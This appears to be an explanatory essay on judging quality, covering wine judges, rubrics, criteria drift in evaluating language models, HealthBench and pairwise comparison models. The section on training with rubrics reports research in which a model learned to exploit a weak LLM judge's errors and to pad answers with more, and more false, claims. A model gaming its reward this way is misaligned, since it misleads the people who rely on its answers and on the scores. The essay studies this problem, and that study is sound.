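The jam experiment bears on validity, but how much it shows depends on how well the experts' ratings measure the jam's quality. If the goal is to find a jam that a particular student will enjoy at breakfast, those ratings may be irrelevant. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that an attitude that changes after someone thinks about reasons is not necessarily worse, and could even be better informed. They also say that the change is particularly likely when people know little about what they are judging. So the finding gives little reason to stop asking professional translators to explain their verdicts, but more reason to be careful about asking customers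 to justify a star rating.

### Whether judges agree with themselves

Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether wine judges give the same wine the same score twice. He used four years of tests, with between 65 and 70 judges a year. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, among which the organisers had hidden three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the three samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked. That fits Sibley's observation that it is easier to rule a quality out than to establish it, although Sibley was writing about concepts, not tasting.

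Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, suggested a pass mark of 0.7 on weighted kappa for a judge to count as expert. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it counts a large discrepancy as worse than a small one. In each of two studies, fewer than 30 percent of the judges would count as expert by this standard.

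Both of Hodgson's results are about reliability. They limit how accurate an individual judge can be, because the three samples were the same wine, so a judge who gave one of them bronze and another gold was wrong at least once. They do not show whether gold medals go to good wines.

An older experiment, which Kahneman and Klein describe, gives an idea of how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians who had used the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Other people had already classified the patients independently. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way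 every time.

Goldberg's formulas also show that someone else can write down part of a judge's tacit standard by studying the judge's verdicts. They suggest that Sibley's man with the rules could occasionally do better than the people he copied, if those people were as inconsistent as the wine judges. The formulas do not refute Sibley, since "psychotic" is not an aesthetic term.

### Expert readers and ordinary readers

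Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the taste of experts and the general public. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. These writers and three AI models from 2024 produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better-written passage without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

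In the first round, the models had the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The study reports readers' choices as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a higher number means readers preferred the AI. Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers pick the AI passage two times out of three, its odds are 2 and the human passage's odds are one half, so the odds ratio is 4. The table therefore also gives the share of choices that went to the AI. For the first round, this share is converted from the odds ratios. Kappa measures how far readers in the same group agreed with one another.

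| AI passages | Readers | Odds ratio for writing quality | Share choosing the AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples only | Trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Instructions and samples only | General readers | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

Readers also compared the passages with one by the original author and judged which was closer in style. The trained writers again went from favouring people (odds ratio 0.16) to favouring the AI (8.16). General readers went from no clear preference (1.06) to a strong preference for the AI (16.65).

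The kappa figures are evidence about reliability. The trained writers agreed with one another fairly well and the general readers hardly at all, so one general reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, even though hundreds of them together show a clear preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because ordinary readers' tastes are diverse. Validity is harder to establish because nobody has an independent measure of how well written a passage is. The trained writers may agree because they can all recognise quality, or because they have attended similar workshops.

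The results count against one form of the charge of prejudice, that the trained writers favoured human passages out of loyalty. To do that, they would have had to recognise which passages were human, and in the second round they preferred the AI's. In the first round they tended to dislike passages that a detection program rated as machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that effect. General readers did not penalise such passages.

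Both groups had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, partly so that the researchers could catch people who were choosing at random. If Wilson and Schooler are right, writing those reasons could have changed some of the general readers' choices. We can't rule this out, because the study had no group that chose without giving reasons. However, like the general readers, most participants in a blind New York Times quiz preferred the AI text (54 percent of more than 86,000).

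A critic who calls a passage bad usually means more than that she dislikes it, so when experts and ordinary readers differ, they may be disagreeing about more than what they like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Kant held that a judgement of taste must be both subjective, in that it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and universal. If he was right, the trained writers were claiming that other readers ought to agree with them.

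The best reason to side with the experts is that they may notice things that other readers would come to care about. A cliché that goes unnoticed in 450 words can become tiresome over 300 pages. Kahneman and Klein mention that Bobby Fischer saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone but recognised as valuable once someone led them through the position. Readers of fiction might similarly stop enjoying a passage once someone points out its clichés. That would support the experts' judgement but not prove it right, because people can also be talked into mistakes, as Stich and Nisbett found with coin tosses.

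However, most books are for ordinary readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues were interested in copyright law, particularly whether AI writing could take sales from the authors whose books the AI was trained on. They regard college-educated readers as generally representative of book buyers. For a question about sales, buyers' preferences are the right standard, even if a critic thinks the buyers have poor taste. Choosing between two short passages is not the same as paying for a novel, though. The preferences of people who read literary translations should count for a similar reason, even though most of them can't check the original.

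Experts have a stronger claim to judge an output when it may have a fault that its users would care about but cannot see. A pharmacist should decide whether a translated leaflet gives the right dose, whatever the patients think. But if the patients can't follow the leaflet, the pharmacist's opinion that it is clear should count for very little.

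## Rubrics and the criteria they leave out

A rubric splits one large judgement into several smaller ones. The judge scores how well an output meets each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and adds the results. Many rubrics are grids with a row for each criterion and a short description of each level, and the judge picks the description that fits best. In the simplest kind, an output earns all of a criterion's points if it meets the criterion and none otherwise.

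Suppose a customer writes to a garden centre: "My orchid looks ill and its roots have gone brown and soft. How do I repot it?" The manager has a rubric for answers about repotting orchids, and two assistants reply.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable potting mix | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says what time of year to repot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says how often to water afterwards | 3 | 3 | 3 |
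| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Answer B leaves out the time of year, but it tells the customer to cut off the soft brown roots, which are rotten, before repotting the plant. Answer A does not mention the roots. An experienced grower would prefer B, because the rot could kill the plant, yet A gets full marks. The manager can add a criterion about rotten roots, but the next customer's orchid may have insects, which the rubric would still not cover.

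### Sadler's case against fixed criteria

Royce Sadler, who studies how teachers assess students, thought that any list of manageable length leaves out some criteria. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), he took more than 50 criteria for written work from published sources, including spelling, relevance, tone and flair, and did not think he had found them all. The usual marking guide has seven to ten. He called the criteria that a marker is consciously using "manifest" and the rest "latent". A latent criterion stays in the background until something in the work brings it to mind, as happens with legibility for most markers when they get an essay they can't read.

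By the 2000s some universities had made rubrics compulsory. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that fixed criteria are indeterminate, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them cannot always produce the right grade, however carefully the marker applies them. More information would not help, because the fault is in the criteria and the rule themselves.

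One reason rubrics leave out criteria is that new ones emerge from the work. A marker may be able to name the quality that makes an essay better than its score, even though the rubric doesn't list it. Counting that quality would break an implied promise to the students that only the listed criteria matter, but ignoring it would mean giving a grade she thinks is wrong. She could add the extra points under the listed criteria, but then the student would get a false explanation of the grade.

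Criteria that seem distinct when a teacher writes them down may also overlap during marking. After scoring an essay for structure and clarity, a marker may find little left to assess under "coherence". A writer also cannot always improve one quality alone, since changing a piece's vocabulary usually changes its tone.

Adding up the scores for each criterion can also give the wrong overall grade. Sadler reports that markers come across brilliant essays that are not outstanding on every criterion, and essays that do well on every criterion but are mediocre overall. Addition lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on any other, even when it shouldn't. Good spelling should not rescue an essay that retells a novel's plot when it was supposed to identify the theme. A marker might instead be using a conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum on every criterion, or a disjunctive rule,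 which requires only one outstanding quality. Criteria can also interact. A joke may improve a warm letter of condolence and ruin a cold one, so no fixed number of points for humour would suit both. An ordinary rubric doesn't allow for any such interactions, though six criteria have 15 possible interactions between pairs alone.

Markers have ways to work around a rubric's missing criteria. Some beginners settle on a total from their general impression and then divide it among the criteria, a habit that Braddock, Lloyd-Jones and Schoer described in 1963. More experienced markers adjust individual scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves, and Sadler found them reluctant to tell students or colleagues that they do this. In such cases the marker chooses the grade first and fits the scores to it, although the completed rubric makes it look as if the grade came from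 the scores.

Sadler's evidence comes mostly from conversations with university teachers, and he does not say how often any of this happens. He also concedes that comparing a rubric's grade with the "true" one leaves open what the true grade is. A marker who feels that an essay deserves more than its score may have noticed an unlisted merit, or may just like the student. Holistic marking, in which the judge grades the work as a whole, also has well-known faults. An average essay looks worse after a run of good ones, and markers can become more lenient or more severe as they work through the pile. Sadler lists these faults and points out that they probably affect the small judgements inside a rubric too.

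He does offer a useful test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, or work that does well on all of them and still isn't good. The garden centre's rubric fails both halves of the test, the first because of Answer B and the second because of Answer A.

### What rubrics are good for

Part of the case for rubrics is fairness. Students who know the criteria in advance can work towards them, and every student faces the same ones. A student's grade then depends less on who else took the course or on preferences the teacher has never stated.

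A rubric also lets people challenge specific parts of a judgment. If the manager of the garden centre had only said that A was better, the assistant who wrote B could have replied only that she disagreed. With the rubric, she can see that she lost three points over the time of year, accept that, and ask why the roots were worth nothing. A second marker can also retrace how the manager reached the total. The rubric was wrong about these two answers, but because the manager had written it down, anyone could see what was missing. This benefit disappears if the marker chose the total first and then set the individual scores to match.

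Rubrics also help to train judges. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, six family physicians scored answers on 11 aspects, such as accuracy and the likelihood of harm. Before scoring, they reviewed the purpose of each aspect and discussed unclear ratings. In *Developing, evaluating and validating a scoring rubric for written case reports*, a team teaching medical students found that its scorers were too inconsistent, rewrote the rubric with clearer descriptions of each level, and got more reliable scores.

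Consistency can make judgements more accurate, as Goldberg found when his formulas beat the clinicians they imitated. Sadler doubts that such findings carry over to marking. Goldberg could check both the formulas and the clinicians against an independent diagnosis, but an essay's grade can only be checked against another person's judgement. This difference is a good reason not to assume that a rubric's weights are right, but a weaker reason to reject rubrics, because markers without one can be as inconsistent as the wine judges.

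### How criteria change during judging

A judge who uses a rubric is supposed to know the criteria before seeing the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people revising their criteria as they graded outputs, and coined the term "criteria drift" for this.

EvalGen is a tool for people who need to check more outputs from a language model than they can read. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several possible tests for each criterion, some as short programs and others as instructions for a model acting as judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test whose results best match the user's marks.

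Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. Seven participants began with criteria, and two began by marking outputs. One of those two said afterwards that they could not have got all the rules from the instructions alone. A participant who had started with criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

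Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but relaxed this to most of the names after seeing how much the outputs varied. Two participants had a criterion against hashtags but meant different things by it. One thought the model should not list Nike if the tweet contained "#Nike", while the other wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, a program that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant.

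Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs. A study of nine people in short sessions can't establish that this is impossible, and four of them do not appear among those whose criteria drifted. But the hashtag case is hard to attribute to haste or a weak model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes with names, but it could not settle whether Nike belongs on the list, because the users wanted different things and at least one had not realised there was a question. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and changing the model would produce new outputs. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep unsettling the criteria.

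A smaller study, *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital's intake chatbot and asked for a list of criteria. The participants could tell good replies from bad ones but struggled to say what was wrong with the bad ones. One paused at a reply containing "it sucks" and could only say that the replies "should not be like that". As they read on, they added criteria and redefined others. They also disagreed about what was good. Two counted a few sympathetic words to the patient as empathy, but another wanted to forbid them as a waste of time.

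Judges may blur criteria together even when the criteria are settled. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a December 2025 study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. At first they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and consistency, and explained their scores. Their explanations often fit a different criterion. They sometimes judged correctness by how detailed an answer was, or relevance by whether they agreed with it. On a question about catching a train to a meeting, the three gave the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the evaluators had merged the criteria into a few overall impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. Long answers with many references did well even when the references were poor.

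The evaluators were three researchers from the team, and their colleagues decided which explanations belonged to which criterion. The list may also cause some of the confusion, since Sadler would expect criteria like these to overlap in use. Either way, adding up the scores could be misleading. If a dozen scores come from three impressions, the total counts each impression several times but appears to cover a dozen separate qualities.

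### Discovery or distortion

When a judge's criteria change, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or the outputs may have led her away from it. Research on preferences suggests that people don't always have a settled preference to discover. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a small win, and the other a smaller chance of a larger win. Many people preferred to play the first but set a higher selling price for the second. A plausible explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money at stake. If these people had been reporting a preference they already had, changing the question should not have reversed it. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

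This makes "discovery" a slightly awkward word for what happened to the couple looking for a flat, because their liking for morning light was new. But they would probably have developed it after seeing other flats too, and they would stand by it a year later. A buyer who sees three damp basements and then falls for a dry one with nothing else to recommend it might not have cared so much about dryness after seeing different flats. It therefore seems better to ask whether a judge would have reached the same criterion after seeing different examples.

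Some evidence suggests that the work a marker has already seen affects how she judges the next piece. Sadler noted that teachers find it hard to judge one piece of work in isolation, and that many read a sample first to fix their idea of excellent and barely satisfactory work. He also observed that once a marker has used a criterion, she is temporarily more sensitive to it. So a marker who has just caught two students inventing references may check the references in the third essay more closely than she did in the first. The two EvalGen participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered it to match what the model could do.

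Blind regrading of the early items can help to show whether a grader's standard changed partway through. Suppose an editor is marking 60 product descriptions and decides halfway through that mentioning a competitor is a fault. When she has finished, a colleague removes her marks from the first 20, shuffles those descriptions with 20 she has not seen, and gives her the pile to mark. If she now marks down the early descriptions that mention competitors, she has been using two standards, and the early ones need new marks. If her marks hardly change, the new criterion has made little difference in practice.

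Hiding the old marks is important because people who can see them may defend them, or may change them to show that they have learned something. One EvalGen participant said twice that they had marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

Regrading would show that the editor's standard had changed, but not whether it had improved. To help find out, a second editor could read the same descriptions in reverse order. Reading order is unlikely to explain the change if both editors end up objecting to competitors' names, but it probably does if each is hardest on whichever fault turned up early in her own pile. Shankar and colleagues let participants revise their grades, but did not run a blind test of this kind.

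A judge can rate consistently and still use the wrong criteria. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of AI advice on kidney disease, the lead investigator rated the models' answers twice, first with an AI's draft ratings in view and later with them hidden. The two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.971). But the same person had written the cases, the criteria and the reference answers, so the agreement is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but not that they are valid.

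### How HealthBench uses physicians' criteria

The largest rubrics are now used to test language models. OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to measure how well models answer questions about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, most of which came from models, not real patients. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. TechRound reports that an answer earns up to 10 points for each criterion it meets, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. It also reports that GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria and produces a score between 0 and 1.

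Writing a separate rubric for each conversation avoids some of Sadler's difficulty. The garden centre's rubric had to cover every orchid, but a physician who has read one conversation about chest pain can list what matters in that case. HealthBench still adds up scores in the way Sadler objected to. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring compensatory, because an answer that leaves out something important can make up the points elsewhere, and uses a threshold instead.

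OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts for checking the model that does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used them to check a different grader, Gemma-4-31B. The set holds 29,511 judgements of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. Macro F1, the measure of agreement, gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 when the labels match perfectly. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others who had labelled the same answer.

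So the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though that agreement was not especially strong. This is reassuring about using a model as a grader, but it concerns only how the grader applies the criteria and can't reveal a criterion that the physicians forgot. The choice of grader also affects the scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for particular conversations and stricter on a set of 34 more general ones, so *MeditronFO* does not compare its scores with published ones.

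HealthBench Professional, a later version, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on this benchmark, warns that the company behind it also sells models, and that a high score does not replace a trial with patients.

### Training a model on an incomplete rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. When the rewards come from a rubric, a second model acts as judge and decides which criteria each answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets out a common formula:

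reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

Answer A about the orchid would earn 10 ÷ 10, or 1, and Answer B would earn 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Training would therefore make the model write more answers like A. A human marker who overrates A misjudges one answer, but a model in training tries a great many answers, and training will strengthen any habit that earns points without improving the answers.

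Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the extent of this problem. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the results, which made it possible to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

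The weak judge made many mistakes, and the model learned to exploit them during training. At each stage, the researchers took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They sometimes accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not the required dose. They also sometimes treated implied content as stated, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or general safety advice when the required content is missing altogether.

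Training with a stronger judge did not solve the problem of criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare medical answers from the model trained with that judge with those from the original, untrained version. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

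The way the rubrics were weighted may explain the decline. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9 percent to being correct or to leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead someone. Translation evaluators often do the reverse and list types of error. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and do not show that the imbalance caused the decline.

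The judges who worked without a rubric were also models, and no physicians compared the answers as wholes. The three models may share a dislike of long answers, just as the evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study shared a liking for them. An overall impression that disagrees with a rubric is not necessarily right. But the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from how they judged. The rise in false claims is also hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

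Another rubric might not have caught the problem. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the stronger judge was still rising when training ended, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained version. In effect, training searches for work that does well on the criteria but still isn't good, which is the kind of work Sadler's test is about.

### Adding criteria by comparing answers

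*Rubric Dropout* keeps the same list of criteria but leaves out a random selection at each step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. This can make the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

Other methods look for missing criteria in the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rezaei and others that adds to a rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers. It does this during training because a model develops new habits as it learns, and someone who wrote the rubric beforehand could not have seen them. In the orchid example, such a method would compare Answers A and B. Only one mentions the rotten roots, and a grower, or a model that knows about plants, could turn that difference into a criterion. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and others, concentrates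 on telling very good answers from merely good ones, where a rubric may give both full marks.

This uses criteria drift deliberately, and it carries the same risk that the outputs will make the standard worse. If most of a model's answers are long, differences between long answers may dominate the rubric. *MetaRubric*, which revises criteria in response to the model's errors, tries to guard against this by preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. Comparison is also limited by the answers available. If neither assistant had mentioned the roots, comparing their answers would not have added the roots to the list.

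## What a comparison can establish without a standard

An experienced grower can tell that Answer B about the orchid is better than Answer A without having a perfect answer in mind. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture on political philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen (2008) defends this kind of judgement. Philosophers such as Rawls had mostly asked what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen thinks people can leave that question open and still decide that the United States would be more just if the 40 million or more people without medical insurance had it and nothing else changed. Similarly, knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and a person can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture.

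Sen adds that knowing the ideal would not produce a ranking, because things can fall short of it in different ways. Suppose one translation of a comic novel loses a pun and another makes the heroine slightly too polite. A perfect translation would have neither flaw, but comparing the two with it does not show which flaw is worse. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) disagrees. It points out that practical thinking about justice includes weighing principles against each other, and holds that such thinking needs a theory of the ideal. For translations, at least, an ideal might show a judge which flaws to look for, but the judge would still need another basis for weighing them.

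Huyen makes a similar point about songs. She might not be able to score a song, but she can tell which of two she likes more. She also reports that the developers of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, found that human annotators could give valuable feedback by comparing two answers, even when the model attempted writing beyond the ability of the best annotators.

Comparing without a standard is harder than the mountain example suggests. In *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of the book Sen published under the same title as the lecture, Bénicourt (2010) objects that people can compare two mountains because they have already agreed to measure height. People disagree about what to measure when they judge justice, and often when they judge a translation.

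In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on values that are hard to compare, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the *covering value*. Philosophy may be better than pushpin, a children's game, for gaining understanding, but worse for developing hand-eye coordination. Chang imagines a piano competition in which the judge awards first prize to Anastice, and Beatrice, who lost, demands a reason. The judge can't justify the prize by saying that Anastice played his favourite Chopin, because the covering value is musical talent. Delightful phrasing is part of musical talent, but it doesn't justify the prize either if Beatrice's phrasing was even more delightful and the judge has no other reason.

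So a comparison does need something one could call a standard, though much less than the sceptic about judging demanded. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows the covering value to be no more than a list of relevant considerations under a made-up name, such as "goodness as a career". The judge doesn't need to know what the best possible career would be. But people often leave the covering value unstated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes. Two translators who disagree about the best version of *Elle n'a jamais su dire non* may then have different uses in mind. Anyone who asks for a comparison should therefore say what the output is for.

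### Turning comparisons into scores

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn comparisons into measurements. His examples in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* include handwriting and children's drawings. Like Chang, he requires the judge to know what to compare, which could be weight, greyness or just "excellence". He also assumes that a person's impression of the same specimen varies, so someone may prefer one child's handwriting in the morning and another's in the afternoon.

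Thurstone used this inconsistency as his unit of measurement. If judges prefer specimen A to specimen B 55 percent of the time, the two are probably close in quality, and if they prefer it 99 percent of the time, the two are far apart. His law gives the distance between their scores, *a* and *b*:

a − b = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here *x* comes from a table of the normal curve and depends only on how often A wins (it is 0 if A wins half the time and 0.84 if A wins 80 percent of the time). The two sigmas measure how much impressions of each specimen fluctuate, and *r* is the correlation between those fluctuations. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens at once, which makes *r* positive. Thurstone thought it was safe to set *r* to zero for complicated things such as handwriting.

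A simpler formula, the Bradley-Terry model, needs only the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here exp(…) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and the further *a* rises above *b*, the closer A's chance of winning gets to 1. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) explains that the two models differ mainly in the curve that converts a score difference into a probability. Thurstone used the normal curve, and Bradley and Terry used the logistic curve.

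Suppose that an agency has three translations of the same page. Its editors prefer A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and B to C in 7 out of 10. The odds of A beating B are 8 to 2, or 4. The odds of B beating C are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds of A beating B equal exp(a − b), so the two odds multiply:

exp(a − b) × exp(b − c) = exp(a − c)

4 × 2.33 = 9.33

Odds of 9.33 to 1 are a probability of 9.33 ÷ 10.33, so A should beat C about 90 percent of the time. Thurstone's law, with equal standard deviations and zero correlation, gives 91 percent.

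Nobody at the agency has yet compared A with C, so the editors can test the prediction. With only ten comparisons, luck could easily change a result by one. If A had beaten B 7 times, the prediction would be 84 percent, and if it had won 9 times, 95 percent. But if A and C win equally often over a long series, the assumption that a single score can describe each translation is wrong.

### Why a threshold needs an anchor

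If the agency gives C a score of 0, then B's score is 0.85 and A's is 2.23. It could add 100 to all three without changing any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives two common conventions for fixing the scores, which are to make them add up to zero or to set one chosen item at zero. Ratios between scores are also meaningless. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* explains that one point on such a scale is not twice as good or twice as beautiful as another, so A's 2.23 does not make it nearly three times as good as B.

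Comparisons alone never show that an output is good enough, because three excellent translations and three terrible ones could win and lose in exactly the same pattern. This doesn't matter if a translation agency only has to choose one. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, makes the same point about justice, where a ranking of policies from less to more just could guide a choice between them without any line between just and unjust. But an agency that promises its clients competent work may have to reject all three translations, and it can't tell from the ranking whether it should.

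An *anchor*, an output whose quality somebody has already settled in another way, can supply the missing threshold. Suppose a senior translator spends an afternoon with the original and picks a fourth translation that is only just fit to send to a client. The agency mixes it in with the others, unlabelled. B beats the anchor 6 times out of 10, and the anchor beats C 6 times out of 10. Each result gives odds of 1.5, and multiplying them gives 2.25, close to the 2.33 that the editors had found for B against C. The anchor's score is about 0.4, so A and B pass and C fails. B's pass is doubtful after so few comparisons. A's looks safer, since by the formula A should beat the anchor about 86 percent of the time.

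The agency still has to judge the anchor without comparing it to anything, but it has to do this only once and can do it carefully. The senior translator doesn't have to state a complete standard. However, if she was too lenient about the anchor, the agency will be too lenient about every translation it compares with the anchor. An anchor chosen for a novel would also be little help in judging a medical leaflet, where a single wrong number may make the whole translation unfit to use.

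An experiment in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) suggests how much a reference point can help. In it, 294 students rated a university applicant called Jane from 0 to 10. Each student saw a single score for her on an unfamiliar exam, and different groups had different information about the exam.

| What students knew about the exam | Rating if Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
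|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that higher was better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without a reference point, students' ratings did not reliably differ by score. Students who knew the average separated the scores above it from those below, but did not reliably distinguish 1,300 from 1,400. Those who knew the best and worst scores distinguished all four scores. An example translation is harder to use than a reference point for a number, but the results fit the idea that one reference point is enough for a pass mark, while finer grades need more. Examiners who mark by comparison face the same problem.

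### Cycles and parity

When we score outputs, we assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. A sensible judge can break this assumption by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when three translations of a film's dialogue differ in accuracy, tone and brevity, and the judge prefers whichever of two translations is better on more of these criteria.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
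|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Translation A beats translation B on accuracy and brevity, B beats translation C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity. A judge can defend each of these choices, yet none of the three translations is best. If an agency runs a knockout, the winner depends on which two meet first. C wins if A and B do, A wins if B and C do, and B wins if A and C do.

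Scores would hide the cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 8 of 10 comparisons. From the first two results, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A will beat C 94 percent of the time (the odds are 4 × 4, or 16), but A wins only 20 percent. If the agency fits scores to all the results, the three translations come out equal, because each has won 10 of its 20 comparisons. Someone who saw only the scores would think the judge had no preferences, so the agency should also look at the individual results.

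The judge could break the cycle by deciding that accuracy matters more than tone and brevity combined, which gives the order A, B, C. But this adds a rule for weighing the criteria, which Chang's list did not include. Three judges who each care about a different criterion can also produce the same cycle by voting, even though each judge's ranking is consistent.

Sen accepts that pairwise comparisons may not lead to a best option. They are certain to do so only if the number of options is finite and the ranking is complete and has no cycles. But he argues that an incomplete ranking can still be useful. If a fourth translation were worse than A, B and C on every criterion, the judge could reject it without ranking the other three.

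Some pairs are hard to rank for another reason. Suppose a careful judge compares two translations of a poem, one lively and the other exact, and finds neither better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the lively one should make it the better of the two. But when the translator corrects a misplaced comma in it, the judge still does not think it better than the exact one. So it seems the original two were not equally good, even though neither was better.

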